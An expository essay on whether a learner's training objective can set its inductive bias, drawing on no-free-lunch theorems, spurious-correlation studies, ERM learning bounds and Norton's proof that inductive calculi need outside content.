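# Whether a learner's inductive bias can be set by its training objective

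## What an inductive bias is, and what it would mean for an objective to set it

In machine learning, a learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over another that fits its training data equally well. A learner needs some such preference because many rules fit the same finite set of examples but make different predictions on new cases. Engineers can introduce the preference through the form of the model, the procedure that adjusts it, the choice of data, or the training objective, which is the quantity that training minimises or maximises. Of these, the objective is closest to a plain statement of what the designer wants, which raises the question of whether a good objective and enough data could supply the bias without help from the model's form or the training procedure.

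### The parts of a supervised learner

The question is easiest to pose for supervised learning, which starts from a collection of pairs, each with an input x and a label y. For example, x might be a photograph, stored as a grid of numbers, and y the word "cow" or "camel". The aim is to find a function from inputs to labels that also gives the right label for photographs outside the collection. The learner's hypothesis class is the set of functions it can output. In a neural network, the architecture (the number of layers, the connections, and the operation each unit performs) fixes this class, and each setting of the network's parameters, its adjustable numbers, determines one function in it.

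A loss scores a single prediction. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one; in practice engineers use a smoother score, such as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The average loss over the n training examples is the empirical risk,

R̂(h) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ),

and the expected risk R(h) is the same average over the whole distribution from which the examples come. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the function in the class with the lowest R̂, in the hope that its R is low too. An optimiser does the searching. For networks it is usually some form of gradient descent, which starts from random parameter values and moves them, step by step, in the direction that lowers the loss. The training objective may be R̂ alone, or R̂ plus a regulariser, a penalty that makes some functions more expensive than others.

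### Mitchell's definition, and hard and soft biases

The classic definition of bias comes from Tom Mitchell's 1980 paper on why learners need biases to generalise. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and desJardins, 1995) quotes his definition of a bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another ...". Gordon and desJardins widen the term to cover every influence on the choice of hypothesis, including consistency with the examples. Mitchell's narrower definition suits the present question better because it covers only the choices that consistency with the data doesn't settle.

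In a toy example from Gordon and desJardins, a learner has to find out which blocks stay put on a table. It sees a small blue cube, which is stable, and a small red sphere, which rolls off. If it prefers to describe blocks by size and colour, it may conclude that small blue blocks are stable. If it can use only shape, it will conclude that cubes are stable. The shape rule correctly predicts that a small blue sphere is unstable, although the first two blocks gave no reason to prefer that rule.

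The learner that may use only shape has a hard bias, because functions of colour lie outside its hypothesis class and no amount of evidence can make it learn one. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) pointed out in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* that a learner cannot learn the right concept if the language in which it represents concepts cannot express it. A learner that merely prefers size and colour to shape has a soft bias, and enough blocks that size and colour fail to classify could still lead it to use shape.

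Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that soft biases are usually the better choice, and he shows how to build one. Take a polynomial of high degree, f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …, and fit it by minimising

misfit to the data + Σ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1.

The factor γʲ grows with the power j, so a coefficient on x¹⁵ adds far more to the penalty than an equal coefficient on x. If the training points lie on a straight line, many settings of the coefficients fit them all exactly, and the penalty leads to the straight line. The fit uses higher powers if the points curve, because the error of a straight line then outweighs the added penalty. On three artificial regression problems, a degree-15 polynomial with this penalty did as well as, or better than, plain polynomials of degree 2 and degree 15 at every training set size.

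A soft bias can come from the architecture as well as from the objective. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) lists penalties and extra constraints in the objective among the usual ways to get a soft bias, along with skip connections, which are part of the architecture and carry a layer's input past the layer. The same preference can often be either a hard bias or a soft one. A convolutional network has a hard bias towards treating all patches of an image alike, because its architecture applies the same weights to each patch. Wilson's soft version starts from a network without that restriction and penalizes both weights that a convolutional network would lack and differences between weights that it would share.

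### Cows on a beach

Suppose that every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A classifier could then label all of them correctly by the shape of the animal or by the colour of the ground. The two rules also agree on new photographs from the same source, so a test on those photographs, which measures in-distribution generalisation, cannot show which rule a classifier has learned. The rules give different labels for a cow on a beach. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is accurate prediction on inputs like this one, which come from a different distribution than the training data.

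*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) ran three photographs of cows through a commercial image recogniser. For a cow in a pasture, the top label was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but no animal. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) made much the same case into a standard thought experiment.

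Three photographs are weak evidence, so Beery and colleagues also measured the effect with images from automatic wildlife cameras at 20 places in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on images from ten of the cameras. It mislabelled 19.06% of the animals in images that the same cameras took on other days, and 41.04% in images from new places. The overall mix of species was similar in both sets, so it probably does not explain the gap. Scenery does not seem to explain all of the gap either, because when they cropped the images to the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the ratio between them rose slightly. Lighting and camera type also vary from place to place.

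Later systems still had this fault as of 2025. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 picture questions that GPT-4o had got wrong because of a misleading cue, such as an umbrella on a sunny day, which suggests rain. They then tested 15 vision-language models on these questions. All 15 scored below the 40.7% expected from random guessing, though they scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. Because the questions were drawn from one model's errors, these results don't reflect everyday error rates. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) still treats reliance on backgrounds as a problem to fix.

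*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) explains why good performance on the training distribution guarantees so little by going back to a central theorem of 1980s learning theory. The theorem assumes that the true function belongs to the hypothesis class and that training and test examples come from the same distribution. Then, given enough examples for the size of the class, it is very probable that every function in the class that fits the training sample also has a low error on fresh examples. The theorem does not cover test examples from a different distribution.

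Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs on pictures whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. The rule "cat or dog, but swap the answer if that pixel is yellow" fits the training pictures perfectly and is nearly as easy for a network to represent as the intended rule, but it gets every picture with a yellow top-left pixel wrong. Nobody expects a practical system to learn this rule, but the theorem does not exclude it. Aaronson and colleagues conclude that out-of-distribution success depends on which hypotheses the learning algorithm favours by default.

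### Three readings of the question

The question "Can the training objective set the inductive bias?" can mean three different things, and people often mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

1. Influence: does changing the objective change how the learner generalises?
2. Determination: do the data and the objective together fix how it generalises?
3. Justification: can the data and the objective give a reason to expect that generalisation to hold on unseen cases?

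An experiment can test Reading 1 by changing the objective, keeping the data, architecture and optimiser fixed, and comparing the predictions on new inputs. Reading 1 already holds in one small case, Wilson's polynomial, but we don't yet know how far the effect extends in large networks or whether designers can direct it.

Reading 2 is a much stronger claim, and a single pair of training runs with the same data and objective but different generalisations would be enough to refute it. Such pairs should be easy to find if *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) is right that inductive biases come from the architecture and the learning algorithm, which includes the optimiser and regularisers as well as the objective. (Optimisers favour some equally good solutions over others, which is known as implicit bias.) *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) changes only the activation function,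 the non-linear operation that each unit of a network applies, and gets better generalisation on datasets where the usual bias towards simple functions seemed likely to hurt. However, it learns each activation function from the dataset in question, so the data also influence the architecture.

Data and architecture can also substitute for each other. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, note that an engineer who wants a network to ignore an object's position in an image can build in convolutions, average the predictions over shifted copies of the input, or add shifted copies to the training set. So if the answer under reading 2 is no for one design, that does not show which ingredient had to supply the preference.

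Reading 3 concerns the reasons for a learner's behaviour, but that behaviour can be fully determined without there being any reasons for it. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example. Inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19. The learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict where 0 goes. One hypothesis class holds the 361 functions of the form a₁x + a₀. Another class of the same size holds the functions x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. ERM over the first class returns f(x) = x and predicts 0, while over the second it returns x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 and predicts 9.

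Each answer is the only function in its class with zero training error. So once someone has picked the class, the data and the loss determine the answer, even for the class that looks absurd. Most readers will rightly feel that the cubics are rigged to suit the three observations. Ebtekar and colleagues ask what, apart from that feeling, makes the straight lines better.

One possible defense of ERM is uniform convergence, a guarantee that training error is close to expected error for all functions in the class at once. This justifies ERM where it holds, but it shows only that training error is a reliable estimate of expected error on the training distribution. *Why and how to construct an epistemic justification of machine learning?* includes networks with very large numbers of parameters among the cases where the guarantee may be unavailable, and looks for other justifications in those cases.

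### The sceptical argument

The case against the objective runs as follows.

- P1. To do better than chance on unseen cases, a learner must prefer some of the functions that fit its training data to others.
- P2. The training data do not contain that preference, since all these functions fit them equally well.
- P3. An objective computed only from the training data adds no preference, since it gives all these functions the same score.
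- C. So the preference comes from somewhere other than the data and such an objective.

Ebtekar and colleagues defend a current version of this, arguing that any method that makes meaningful predictions starts from a bias "external to the data". They support P1 and P2 by counting the functions that remain possible after any set of observations.

The argument as stated is about where the preference comes from, so it applies to reading 2. To apply it to reading 3, we have to replace "the preference" with "a reason for the preference" throughout. One version could be sound even if the other is not, because a lucky random starting point could be the source of a good preference without being a reason for it. The argument also does not rule out reading 1. Wilson's penalty changes the generalisation, but it is a function of the coefficients, not of the data, so P3 does not apply to it. A sceptic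 will add that Wilson chose the penalty, and that his choice is the "somewhere other" in the conclusion.

Classical learning theory gives grounds for disputing P1. Its theorem covers every function in the class that fits the data, so a learner with a small enough class and enough data can pick any of them. The sceptic answers that the preference now lies in the choice of class, and the example of lines and cubics shows how much can depend on that choice.

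P2 has more opponents. Goyal and Bengio describe built-in priors as "training data in disguise" and allow that more data can make up for weaker priors, though they also think larger datasets and more computing power will not be enough without further biases. Richard Sutton, whose 2019 essay Ebtekar and colleagues discuss, holds that building in our own ideas of how thinking works fails in the long run. His claim is about how much to build in by hand, and it leaves room for some built-in bias; the convolutional network, his own example of success, has a strong one. Other researchers look for the preference in data from earlier tasks. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that applying lessons from old tasks to a new one is itself an inductive step, so P2 applies to that step too.

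Arjovsky and colleagues challenge P2 and P3 together. Most engineers shuffle their examples into one pool, which destroys the record of which source each came from. Suppose that 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, and 90% in another's. The link between cows and grass then varies while the link between cows and cow shapes does not, and an objective that compares the two sources can penalise a predictor for relying on the link that varies. Such an objective uses only data, but it needs the sources to differ in the right way. If every cow in both countries stood on grass, the shape rule and the ground rule would again get the same score. The objective also relies on the assumption that what held steady across the training sources will hold steady elsewhere, and much of the dispute is about whether that assumption is one more preference from outside.

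Others accept the whole argument but disagree about what "somewhere other" is. For Aaronson and colleagues, it is a version of Occam's razor that favours functions of few features. Ebtekar and colleagues favour short programs, where "short" is relative to the information the learner already has. Norton, in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, argues that no universal rule is adequate and that facts specific to each domain determine which inductive inferences are good there. On his view, a reason to rely on shape would be a fact about cows, such as that they keep their shape when they walk onto sand. That reason would not apply in a domain where shapes change and backgrounds stay the same.

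## No-free-lunch theorems: why data alone favour no prediction

Premise P2 of the sceptical argument is that training data give no reason to prefer one function that fits them over another. When there are finitely many inputs and labels, one can prove this by counting. The proof gives the simplest of the no-free-lunch theorems, which state that all learners perform equally well on unseen inputs when averaged over all possible target functions with equal weight.

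### Counting the functions that fit

Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible labels, and a learner has seen the correct labels of m inputs, where m is less than n. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit these observations, and that at any unseen input x′, each of the k labels is the value of exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of those functions.

A function can be written as a table with one row for each input. The observations fill m of the n rows, and each of the remaining n − m rows can hold any of the k labels, so there are kⁿ⁻ᵐ ways to complete the table. If we also fill in the row for x′, n − m − 1 rows remain open, and the number of ways to complete them is the same whichever label we put at x′.

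So whatever the learner predicts at x′, its prediction is right for one in k of the fitting functions and wrong for the others. This is true however the learner makes its prediction, even if it fits the training data poorly, because all the fitting functions would have produced the same training data and therefore the same prediction.

The numbers get large quickly. In the example of lines and cubics, the learner has seen three of the 19 inputs (4, 8 and 11, each with itself as the label). Then 19¹⁶ functions fit, which is about 288 quintillion, and 19¹⁵ of them, about 15 quintillion, give any particular label at 0. The identity, f₁(x) = x, gives 0 there. The cubic

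f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

gives 9, with all arithmetic modulo 19. The product in f₂ is zero at each observed input, so f₂ has to agree with f₁ on the data. If we multiply that product by a constant c, we get another function that fits, and its value at 0 is 9c. As c runs from 0 to 18, 9c takes each of the 19 possible values once. So even someone who had decided in advance to use a polynomial of degree three or less would find the fitting candidates split evenly over every possible answer.

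A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each function, and discards the functions that conflict with the data. Suppose the prior is meant to be neutral and gives all 19¹⁹ functions the same probability. After three observations, the surviving functions are still equally probable, so each label at input 0 still has a probability of 1/19. After eighteen observations, each label at the one remaining input would also have a probability of 1/19. The learner retains the labels it has observed, but they give it no reason to favour any label at an input it hasn't observed.

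Trial and error doesn't help either. Ebtekar and colleagues consider a statistician who randomly picks a function that fits the data, checks it against some held-out examples, and tries another if it fails. The function that eventually passes is right on the held-out examples, but its values on all other inputs are as random as before.

The usual advice from learning theory is to choose a small hypothesis class, because a small class is unlikely to contain a bad function that fits the training data by luck. The example has 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less and only 361 lines, but the rigged class of cubics is as small as the class of lines. A small class protects against overfitting, in which a function has low error on the training data but not on fresh data. It may still contain nothing close to the true function, depending on which class it is. Any line agrees with f₂ on at most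 three of the 19 inputs, and any member of the rigged class agrees with f₁ on at most three.

More data can separate these two classes. If the learner next saw that input 0 has label 0, no function in the rigged class would fit, and if it saw that input 0 has label 9, no line would. In both cases, 19¹⁵ of all possible functions would still fit the data, with equal numbers giving each label at the next unseen input. A general preference for low-degree polynomials wouldn't be safe either. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a function that gives inputs 0 through 9 the label 0 and inputs 10 through 18 the label 10. It is easy to describe, but a low-degree polynomial fits it very badly.

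### The missing preference in bits

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, propose a way to measure how much preference a task requires beyond its training data. They take all the functions in some broad space that fit the data, and ask what share of them also generalise well:

I = −log₂(share of the fitting functions that generalise well).

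Each bit halves the set of candidates. In the 19-label example, if only the true function counts as good, the share of good functions is 1 in 19¹⁶, and I is 16 × log₂ 19, or about 68 bits. Singling out a function from scratch takes about 81 bits, and the three observations supplied about 13 of them. If at most one mistake on the 16 unseen inputs is acceptable, 289 functions count as good and I falls to about 60 bits.

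The choice of function space matters much more. If we count only polynomials of degree three or less and the truth is the identity, 19 functions fit the data and the learner lacks about 4 bits. If we count only lines, it lacks none, because whoever restricted the space to lines supplied the missing bits.

Nobody can count the fitting functions for a real task, so in 2023 Boopathy and colleagues derived an upper bound and then approximated it. Their space contains all functions that do not vary too rapidly as the input changes. They arrived at about 10⁴¹ bits for ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, and about 10¹⁴⁵ bits for a task built from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. In the Omniglot task, a learner sees one example of each of 20 characters and has to classify new ones. They say they aimed to capture trends rather than give precise values, and both figures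 are far larger than the size of any practical model.

In their formula, the number of free dimensions in the space of functions grows exponentially with the number of ways the inputs can vary, while each training example removes only a fixed number. The required bias remained enormous even when they increased the amount of ImageNet data in the formula by many orders of magnitude. Without a strong bias, an example constrains the function only near that example.

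Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, replaced the bound with a direct estimate. They sampled random functions fitted to the training set, recorded the test error of each, fitted a curve to the distribution of errors, and used the curve to estimate the probability of reaching a chosen low error. They did this for the space of smooth functions built from a Gaussian kernel, which makes predictions at nearby inputs similar, and for the space of functions that a nine-layer neural network reaches when gradient descent trains it from random starting points.

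| Task | Upper bound, 2023 (bits) | Kernel functions, 2024 (bits) | Neural networks, 2024 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing an inverted pendulum | 4.41 × 10⁹ | 29 | 1.0 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.48 × 10¹⁶ | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3.43 × 10³² | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Omniglot | 1.79 × 10¹⁴⁵ | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

The columns are not strictly comparable. The two papers use somewhat different versions of the pendulum task, and the 2024 version of Omniglot has five characters to choose from instead of 20. The kernel figures also need caution. No sample could contain an event with a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶⁸, so these figures depend on the shape of the fitted curve far beyond the data.

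Still, the gap between the last two columns is evidence of where the preference comes from. A randomly initialised network that has learned the MNIST training set needs far less further guidance than a random kernel function that fits the same digits, because most of the guidance came with the choice of a neural network and gradient descent. The network's advantage is smaller on Omniglot. Boopathy and colleagues suggest this is because a plain network has no built-in assumption that a new character should relate to its label as the example characters relate to theirs.

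### Wolpert's theorem

David Wolpert published the best-known no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning in 1996. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) restate it for two labels in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*. Wolpert allows noisy labels, so the same input may have label 1 on 70% of occasions and label 0 on the rest. He measures a learner's error only on inputs outside its training set, then averages this error over all possible situations, with the probability of label 1 at each input spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average is exactly 1/2 for every learner and every training set with fewer examples than there are inputs.

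This follows for much the same reason as the counting result. At an unseen input, the probability of label 1 averages 1/2 and is unrelated to anything the learner has seen, so either guess is wrong half the time on average. Without noise, the argument reduces to counting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald imagine someone who classifies bowls of oatmeal as tasty or not tasty by temperature, colour and smell, each with two values, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Once the labels of six kinds are known, there are four possible ways to label the other two. Any classifier gets both right in one of these cases, one right in two cases, and neither right in the last.

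Von Luxburg and Schölkopf explain the same idea more intuitively in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008). For every distribution on which a classifier does well on the test points, there is an inverse distribution on which it does badly, and if both count equally, the good and bad results cancel out.

Wolpert explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that he excludes the training inputs because a learner can do well on them by reproducing labels it has already seen. Including them would hide how well it does on new inputs. The test inputs still come from the same distribution as the training inputs, with the ones already seen removed, so excluding them is different from out-of-distribution testing.

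Wolpert concluded from the theorem that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. In his view, for example, cross-validation has no better formal justification than anti-cross-validation. Cross-validation tests several learners on data held back from training and keeps the one with the lowest error, while anti-cross-validation keeps the one with the highest. He added that he was not claiming that algorithms do equally well in practice.

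### Whether all targets should count equally

The counting result assigns no probabilities to functions. It shows beyond dispute that the observations do not logically favour any label at an unseen input. Wolpert's average also requires us to give every possible target the same weight.

Critics objected early on that the uniform weighting already contains the conclusion. If all functions are equally probable, the labels at different inputs are independent, so the observed labels give no information about the rest. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe the weighting as an assumption that learning is impossible, and it is unsurprising that all learners then do equally badly. Wolpert replied that other weightings could favour one learner as easily as another, and that averaging over the possible weightings gives the same result. But this second average also treats all its cases as equal, so the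 same objection applies. Wolpert also argued that anyone who uses an algorithm must show that the true weighting suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he must first justify the uniform weighting.

I think they are right about this, but a weaker theorem survives without any weighting.

Any learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. In the 19-label example, a learner that picks the identity fails if the true function is f₂, while a learner that picks f₂ succeeds. This is enough to support P1, because no learner can do well in every situation where some learner does. It gives no reason to expect a learner to fail in the actual world.

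Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) present evidence against the uniform weighting in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. There are few short programs, so few strings have one. For instance, at most one string in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself. A uniform weighting therefore puts almost all its weight on data without any usable pattern.

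Real labels differ from uniformly random ones, and a trained classifier can show this. If the classifier gives the correct label probability p, that label takes about −log₂ p bits to store. Anyone who has the inputs can then recover all the labels from these bits and a description of the classifier. The labels are compressible if the bits and the description together take up much less space than the labels written out directly. Goldblum and colleagues found that the labels compressed substantially for most of the tables of data they tried and for two standard sets of small photographs. They could reject the hypothesis that the photographs' labels were uniformly random with extremely high confidence.

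They also looked for a matching preference in the learners. They turned rows of tabular data, such as records of airline delays, into images with one pixel per feature, and trained small convolutional networks on them. The networks did well although the data had no spatial structure. A bound on their test error, based on how far the trained networks could be compressed, came close to the actual error. They also measured the probability that versions of the language model GPT-3 assigned to number sequences such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which come from short arithmetic formulas. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for a sequence got longer.

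Goldblum and colleagues had GPT-2 models with random parameters generate sequences of ten binary symbols. Sequences that repeat a short pattern came up exponentially more often than complex ones. Training on text strengthened this preference, but it was there before any data or objective had shaped the models, so in these models it must have come from the architecture and the way engineers set the initial parameters. Ten binary symbols are a very small test, but the result agrees with the sceptical conclusion that some preference comes from outside the data and the objective.

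So Goldblum and colleagues undermine the uniform average but leave the counting result intact. They explain why one broad preference for simplicity can serve many tasks, which is a good answer to people who cite Wolpert to argue that every problem needs its own specially designed learner. As a justification, however, their evidence is itself inductive. It comes from datasets that people have already collected, and the expectation that the next dataset will be compressible too goes beyond them. (Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the count applies equally to a sequence of tasks, and they turn to a prior over all programs for an answer.)

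### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald make a different argument, which needs no claim about the world in general. Wolpert treats a learning algorithm as a function that takes data and returns a classifier. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model, where the model is a hypothesis class or a Bayesian prior. ERM, for example, has no output until someone supplies a hypothesis class. They argue that it is fair to demand that such an algorithm do about as well as the supplied model allows.

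For ERM there is a proof that it does. Let H be a finite hypothesis class, n the number of training examples, and ĥ the function that ERM picks. If the error on each example is 0 or 1, then

average R(ĥ) − lowest R(h) in H ≤ √(ln|H| / 2n),

where the average is over random training sets. The proof starts from a single function chosen in advance. Its error rate on n independent examples is probably close to its expected error. To control the gap for all the functions in H together, one pays the price of the term ln|H|, which grows slowly. ERM picks a function whose training error is no higher than that of the best function in H, so on average its expected error can exceed the best one only by the size of this gap.

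With 361 functions and 1,000 examples, the bound is about 0.05. With three examples it is 0.99, which guarantees almost nothing, since an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound depends on the size of the class, not on which functions it contains, so the lines and the rigged cubics get the same guarantee, provided someone fixed the class before looking at the data.

The guarantee separates ERM from its opposite, anti-ERM, which picks the function with the highest training error. By the same mathematics, anti-ERM approaches the worst function in the class. This seems to contradict Wolpert's theorem, on which both have an average error of 1/2. The bound, unlike Wolpert's theorem, counts inputs from the training set, but with 40 binary features, evenly distributed inputs and fewer than a million examples, this changes the expected error by only about one in a million, too little to explain the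 conflict. Sterkenburg and Grünwald resolve it by noting that under Wolpert's uniform weighting, and with enough examples for the bound to be tight, the best and the worst function in the class both have an expected error close to 1/2, so ERM can find nearly the best function and still do no better than chance.

This gives a conditional answer to reading 3, the question of justification. If we have reason to think a class contains a good function, we have reason to trust ERM with that class. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the reason for choosing the class must come from elsewhere, and that looking for it leads back to the general problem of induction.

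They also acknowledge that deep learning fits their account poorly. A large network can represent almost any continuous function, so its hypothesis class hardly favours some functions over others. Many parameter settings reach zero training error, and the optimiser affects which of them training finds. The model and the algorithm can therefore no longer be cleanly separated, so it is unclear what the justification should be relative to.

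### When the test data come from elsewhere

The proof for ERM assumes that the training and test examples come from the same distribution. Because the training examples are independent draws from it, the training error is a good estimate of the expected error R on that distribution. R is the error we care about because the test examples come from that distribution too. If they come from a different one, the training error is still a good estimate of R, but R is no longer the error we care about. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that one can relax the assumption of independent draws somewhat, but that the guarantees do not reach much beyond data whose statistical properties stay constant.

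In the cows and camels example, the shape rule and the ground rule both have an expected error of zero on the training distribution. If H contains both, ERM may return either, and the guarantee holds either way. More photographs of cows in pastures tighten the bound, but both rules still have an expected error of zero.

Validation has the same limit. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if an engineer chose among 100 million models using a validation set of 20,000 examples, the chosen model's validation and test errors would differ by less than 3.4 percentage points with a probability above 99%. This result supports automatic model selection, but it holds only when the validation and test examples come from the same source.

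Some guarantee is still possible if the training and test distributions overlap. When no event differs in probability by more than τ between them, the error rate of any fixed classifier differs by at most τ. This is useful when the mix of photographs changes slightly, but if the test set consists entirely of beach scenes that never occurred in training, τ is 1 and the guarantee is empty. The 2023 bound of Boopathy and colleagues also depends on the distance between the two distributions. As that distance grows, a function must be closer to the true one to qualify as good, so the bound on the number of missing bits rises.

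## Norton's proof that inductive inference needs content from outside

*A Demonstration of the Incompleteness of Calculi of Inductive Inference* (Norton, 2018) proves that, under certain conditions, no system of rules for measuring evidential support can determine every relation of support in a domain without some judgement of support from outside it. The result covers the probability calculus and many of its rivals. Norton argues that enlarging the calculation doesn't remove this need, however large it becomes, so adding evidence about which hypothesis classes have worked would not by itself supply the reason for choosing one.

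### Support and entailment

Norton writes [A|B] for the strength with which proposition B supports proposition A. This may be the conditional probability of A given B or another measure. He assumes that these strengths are ordered and have a highest and a lowest value. Every proposition supports itself with the highest strength, and B supports A with the lowest when B contradicts A. A calculus of inductive inference is a set of rules for computing these strengths mechanically.

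The propositions form a Boolean algebra. It contains every proposition one can build from a starting set with "and", "or" and "not". Logically equivalent sentences count as the same proposition. The atoms are the most specific propositions, apart from the contradiction. Any other proposition that could be true is a disjunction of atoms, meaning several atoms joined by "or".

Norton's later introduction to the proof, *No Place to Stand* (2021), uses the example of a hunt for an art thief. The police know the thief is in exactly one of four cities: Boston, New York, Philadelphia or Pittsburgh. These four possibilities are the atoms. The police then learn the thief is in an Atlantic port, which rules out Pittsburgh, so their evidence is the disjunction "Boston or New York or Philadelphia".

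A calculus is complete if it fixes all the strengths of support in a domain without any judgement of support from outside. Norton reasons that the rules of such a calculus have only the entailments among the propositions to work with. He calls a logic deductively definable if its strengths depend only on what entails what. This sounds very restrictive, but the classical definition of probability meets the condition. If #A is the number of atoms in A, the classical definition is

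[A|B] = #(A & B) / #B.

The port evidence then supports "Boston" with strength 1/3. It supports "Boston or Pittsburgh" equally, although it rules out Pittsburgh. Norton finds this odd and describes another logic, specific conditioning, that multiplies the classical value by #(A & B)/#A. There, "Boston" still gets 1/3, but "Boston or Pittsburgh" gets only 1/6. Both logics are deductively definable, because a proposition's entailments determine how many atoms it has.

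A rule can easily break the condition, for example by giving the first atom the least weight, the second a little more, and so on. The entailments do not show which atom is first, so whoever wrote the rule must have got that information from somewhere else.

### The symmetry theorem

If we swap the names "Boston" and "New York" throughout the algebra, every entailment stays the same. "Boston" entailed the port evidence before the swap, and "New York" entails it after. In a deductively definable logic, the port evidence must therefore support Boston and New York equally.

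The same holds for any relabelling of the atoms, and this leads to a general theorem. In the simplest case, where the strength depends only on how A and B relate to each other and to the atoms, there must be a function f such that

[A|B] = f(#(A & B), #(A & not-B), #(not-A & B), #(not-A & not-B)).

To see why, take another pair of propositions, C and D, with the same four counts. Since the four combinations do not overlap and together cover the whole algebra, we can pair off the atoms so that A turns into C and B turns into D. This relabelling preserves all entailments, so [A|B] must equal [C|D]. Norton proves the theorem for any finite list of m propositions, where f takes 2ᵐ counts. The list could include every hypothesis and every piece of evidence in science.

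### Splitting the atoms

The four-city algebra is too coarse to show whether one city has more hiding places than another. If New York has more than Boston, the police can represent this by replacing the atom "New York" with a disjunction of propositions that each name one hiding place, which Norton calls a disjunctive refinement. With r hiding places in Boston, s in New York and t in Philadelphia, the classical definition gives Boston a support of r/(r + s + t).

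Refinement can make a calculation more accurate. Suppose a dart lands at random on a square board, and we want the probability that it hits the largest circle that fits inside the square. The right answer is π/4, or about 0.785. With ten equally probable atoms, the closest we can get is 0.8, and with 100 atoms it is 0.79.

Other refinements should not change the support. A die that lands on the left of the table is no more likely to show a one than a die that lands on the right. But if we split the atom "one" into "one, on the left" and "one, on the right" and leave the other five atoms whole, the classical definition raises the support for "one" from 1/6 to 2/7.

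Norton's second condition, asymptotic stability, requires that such changes eventually become negligible. Each strength in the list must approach a single limit, however the refinement proceeds. That is, for any margin around the limit, some refinement brings the strength within that margin, and no later refinement takes it out.

The two conditions conflict even with only two atoms, a₁ and a₂. By the symmetry theorem, the disjunction "a₁ or a₂" supports each equally. If we split a₁ into 99 parts, the disjunction has 100 atoms, 99 from a₁ and one from a₂, and the classical definition gives a support of 0.99 for a₁ and 0.01 for a₂. Splitting a₂ into 99 parts instead reverses these values.

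Further refinement can reverse the result indefinitely. After the first split of a₁, dividing a₂ into 9,801 parts gives a₂ 99% of the atoms. Splitting a₁ further reverses the result again, and so on. A deductively definable logic cannot prevent this, because useful and misleading splits have the same form. The only way to keep the strengths of support stable is to give 99 atoms out of 100 the same support as one atom out of 100.

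### The no-go theorem

The full theorem needs a third condition, continuity. Roughly, if one of the counts in f stays fixed while the others grow very large, the fixed count's exact size should no longer matter. Norton proves that if a logic on finite Boolean algebras is deductively definable, asymptotically stable and continuous, all its strengths of support, including the highest and the lowest, converge to a single value under refinement, which makes the logic useless.

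The first of the proof's two steps compares strengths in the same class, meaning that their propositions have the same pattern of entailments and contradictions. For any two such strengths, [A|B] and [C|D], we can raise any nonzero count to any higher number by splitting atoms. We can therefore refine the algebra one way for A and B and another way for C and D so that both refinements produce the same counts. The strengths are then equal by the symmetry theorem, and they stay equal if we continue both refinements while keeping the counts matched. Stability means that each strength has only one limit, so the two limits must be the same.

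A count of zero stays at zero under any refinement, because there is no atom to split. For example, if B entails A, no atom belongs to both B and not-A. The first step therefore does not settle whether different classes have different limits.

In the second step, Norton uses continuity to connect the classes. Under the classical definition, if five atoms belong to B but not to A and all the other counts grow without limit, [A|B] approaches 1, the value it would have if B entailed A. If five atoms belong to both A and B and the other counts grow without limit, [A|B] approaches 0, the value for a contradiction. But both cases start from the same class, in which none of the four counts is zero, and by the first step this class can have only one limit. So 0 and 1 would have to be equal, and the classical definition therefore cannot be stable. For an arbitrary logic, Norton moves from class to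 class by setting one count at a time to zero, to show that all the classes share a limit.

Norton (2010) had presented a simpler version of the result, but he later acknowledged that it overlooked the need for continuity. Without continuity, each class can keep its own limit, so a logic can still distinguish entailment from contradiction.

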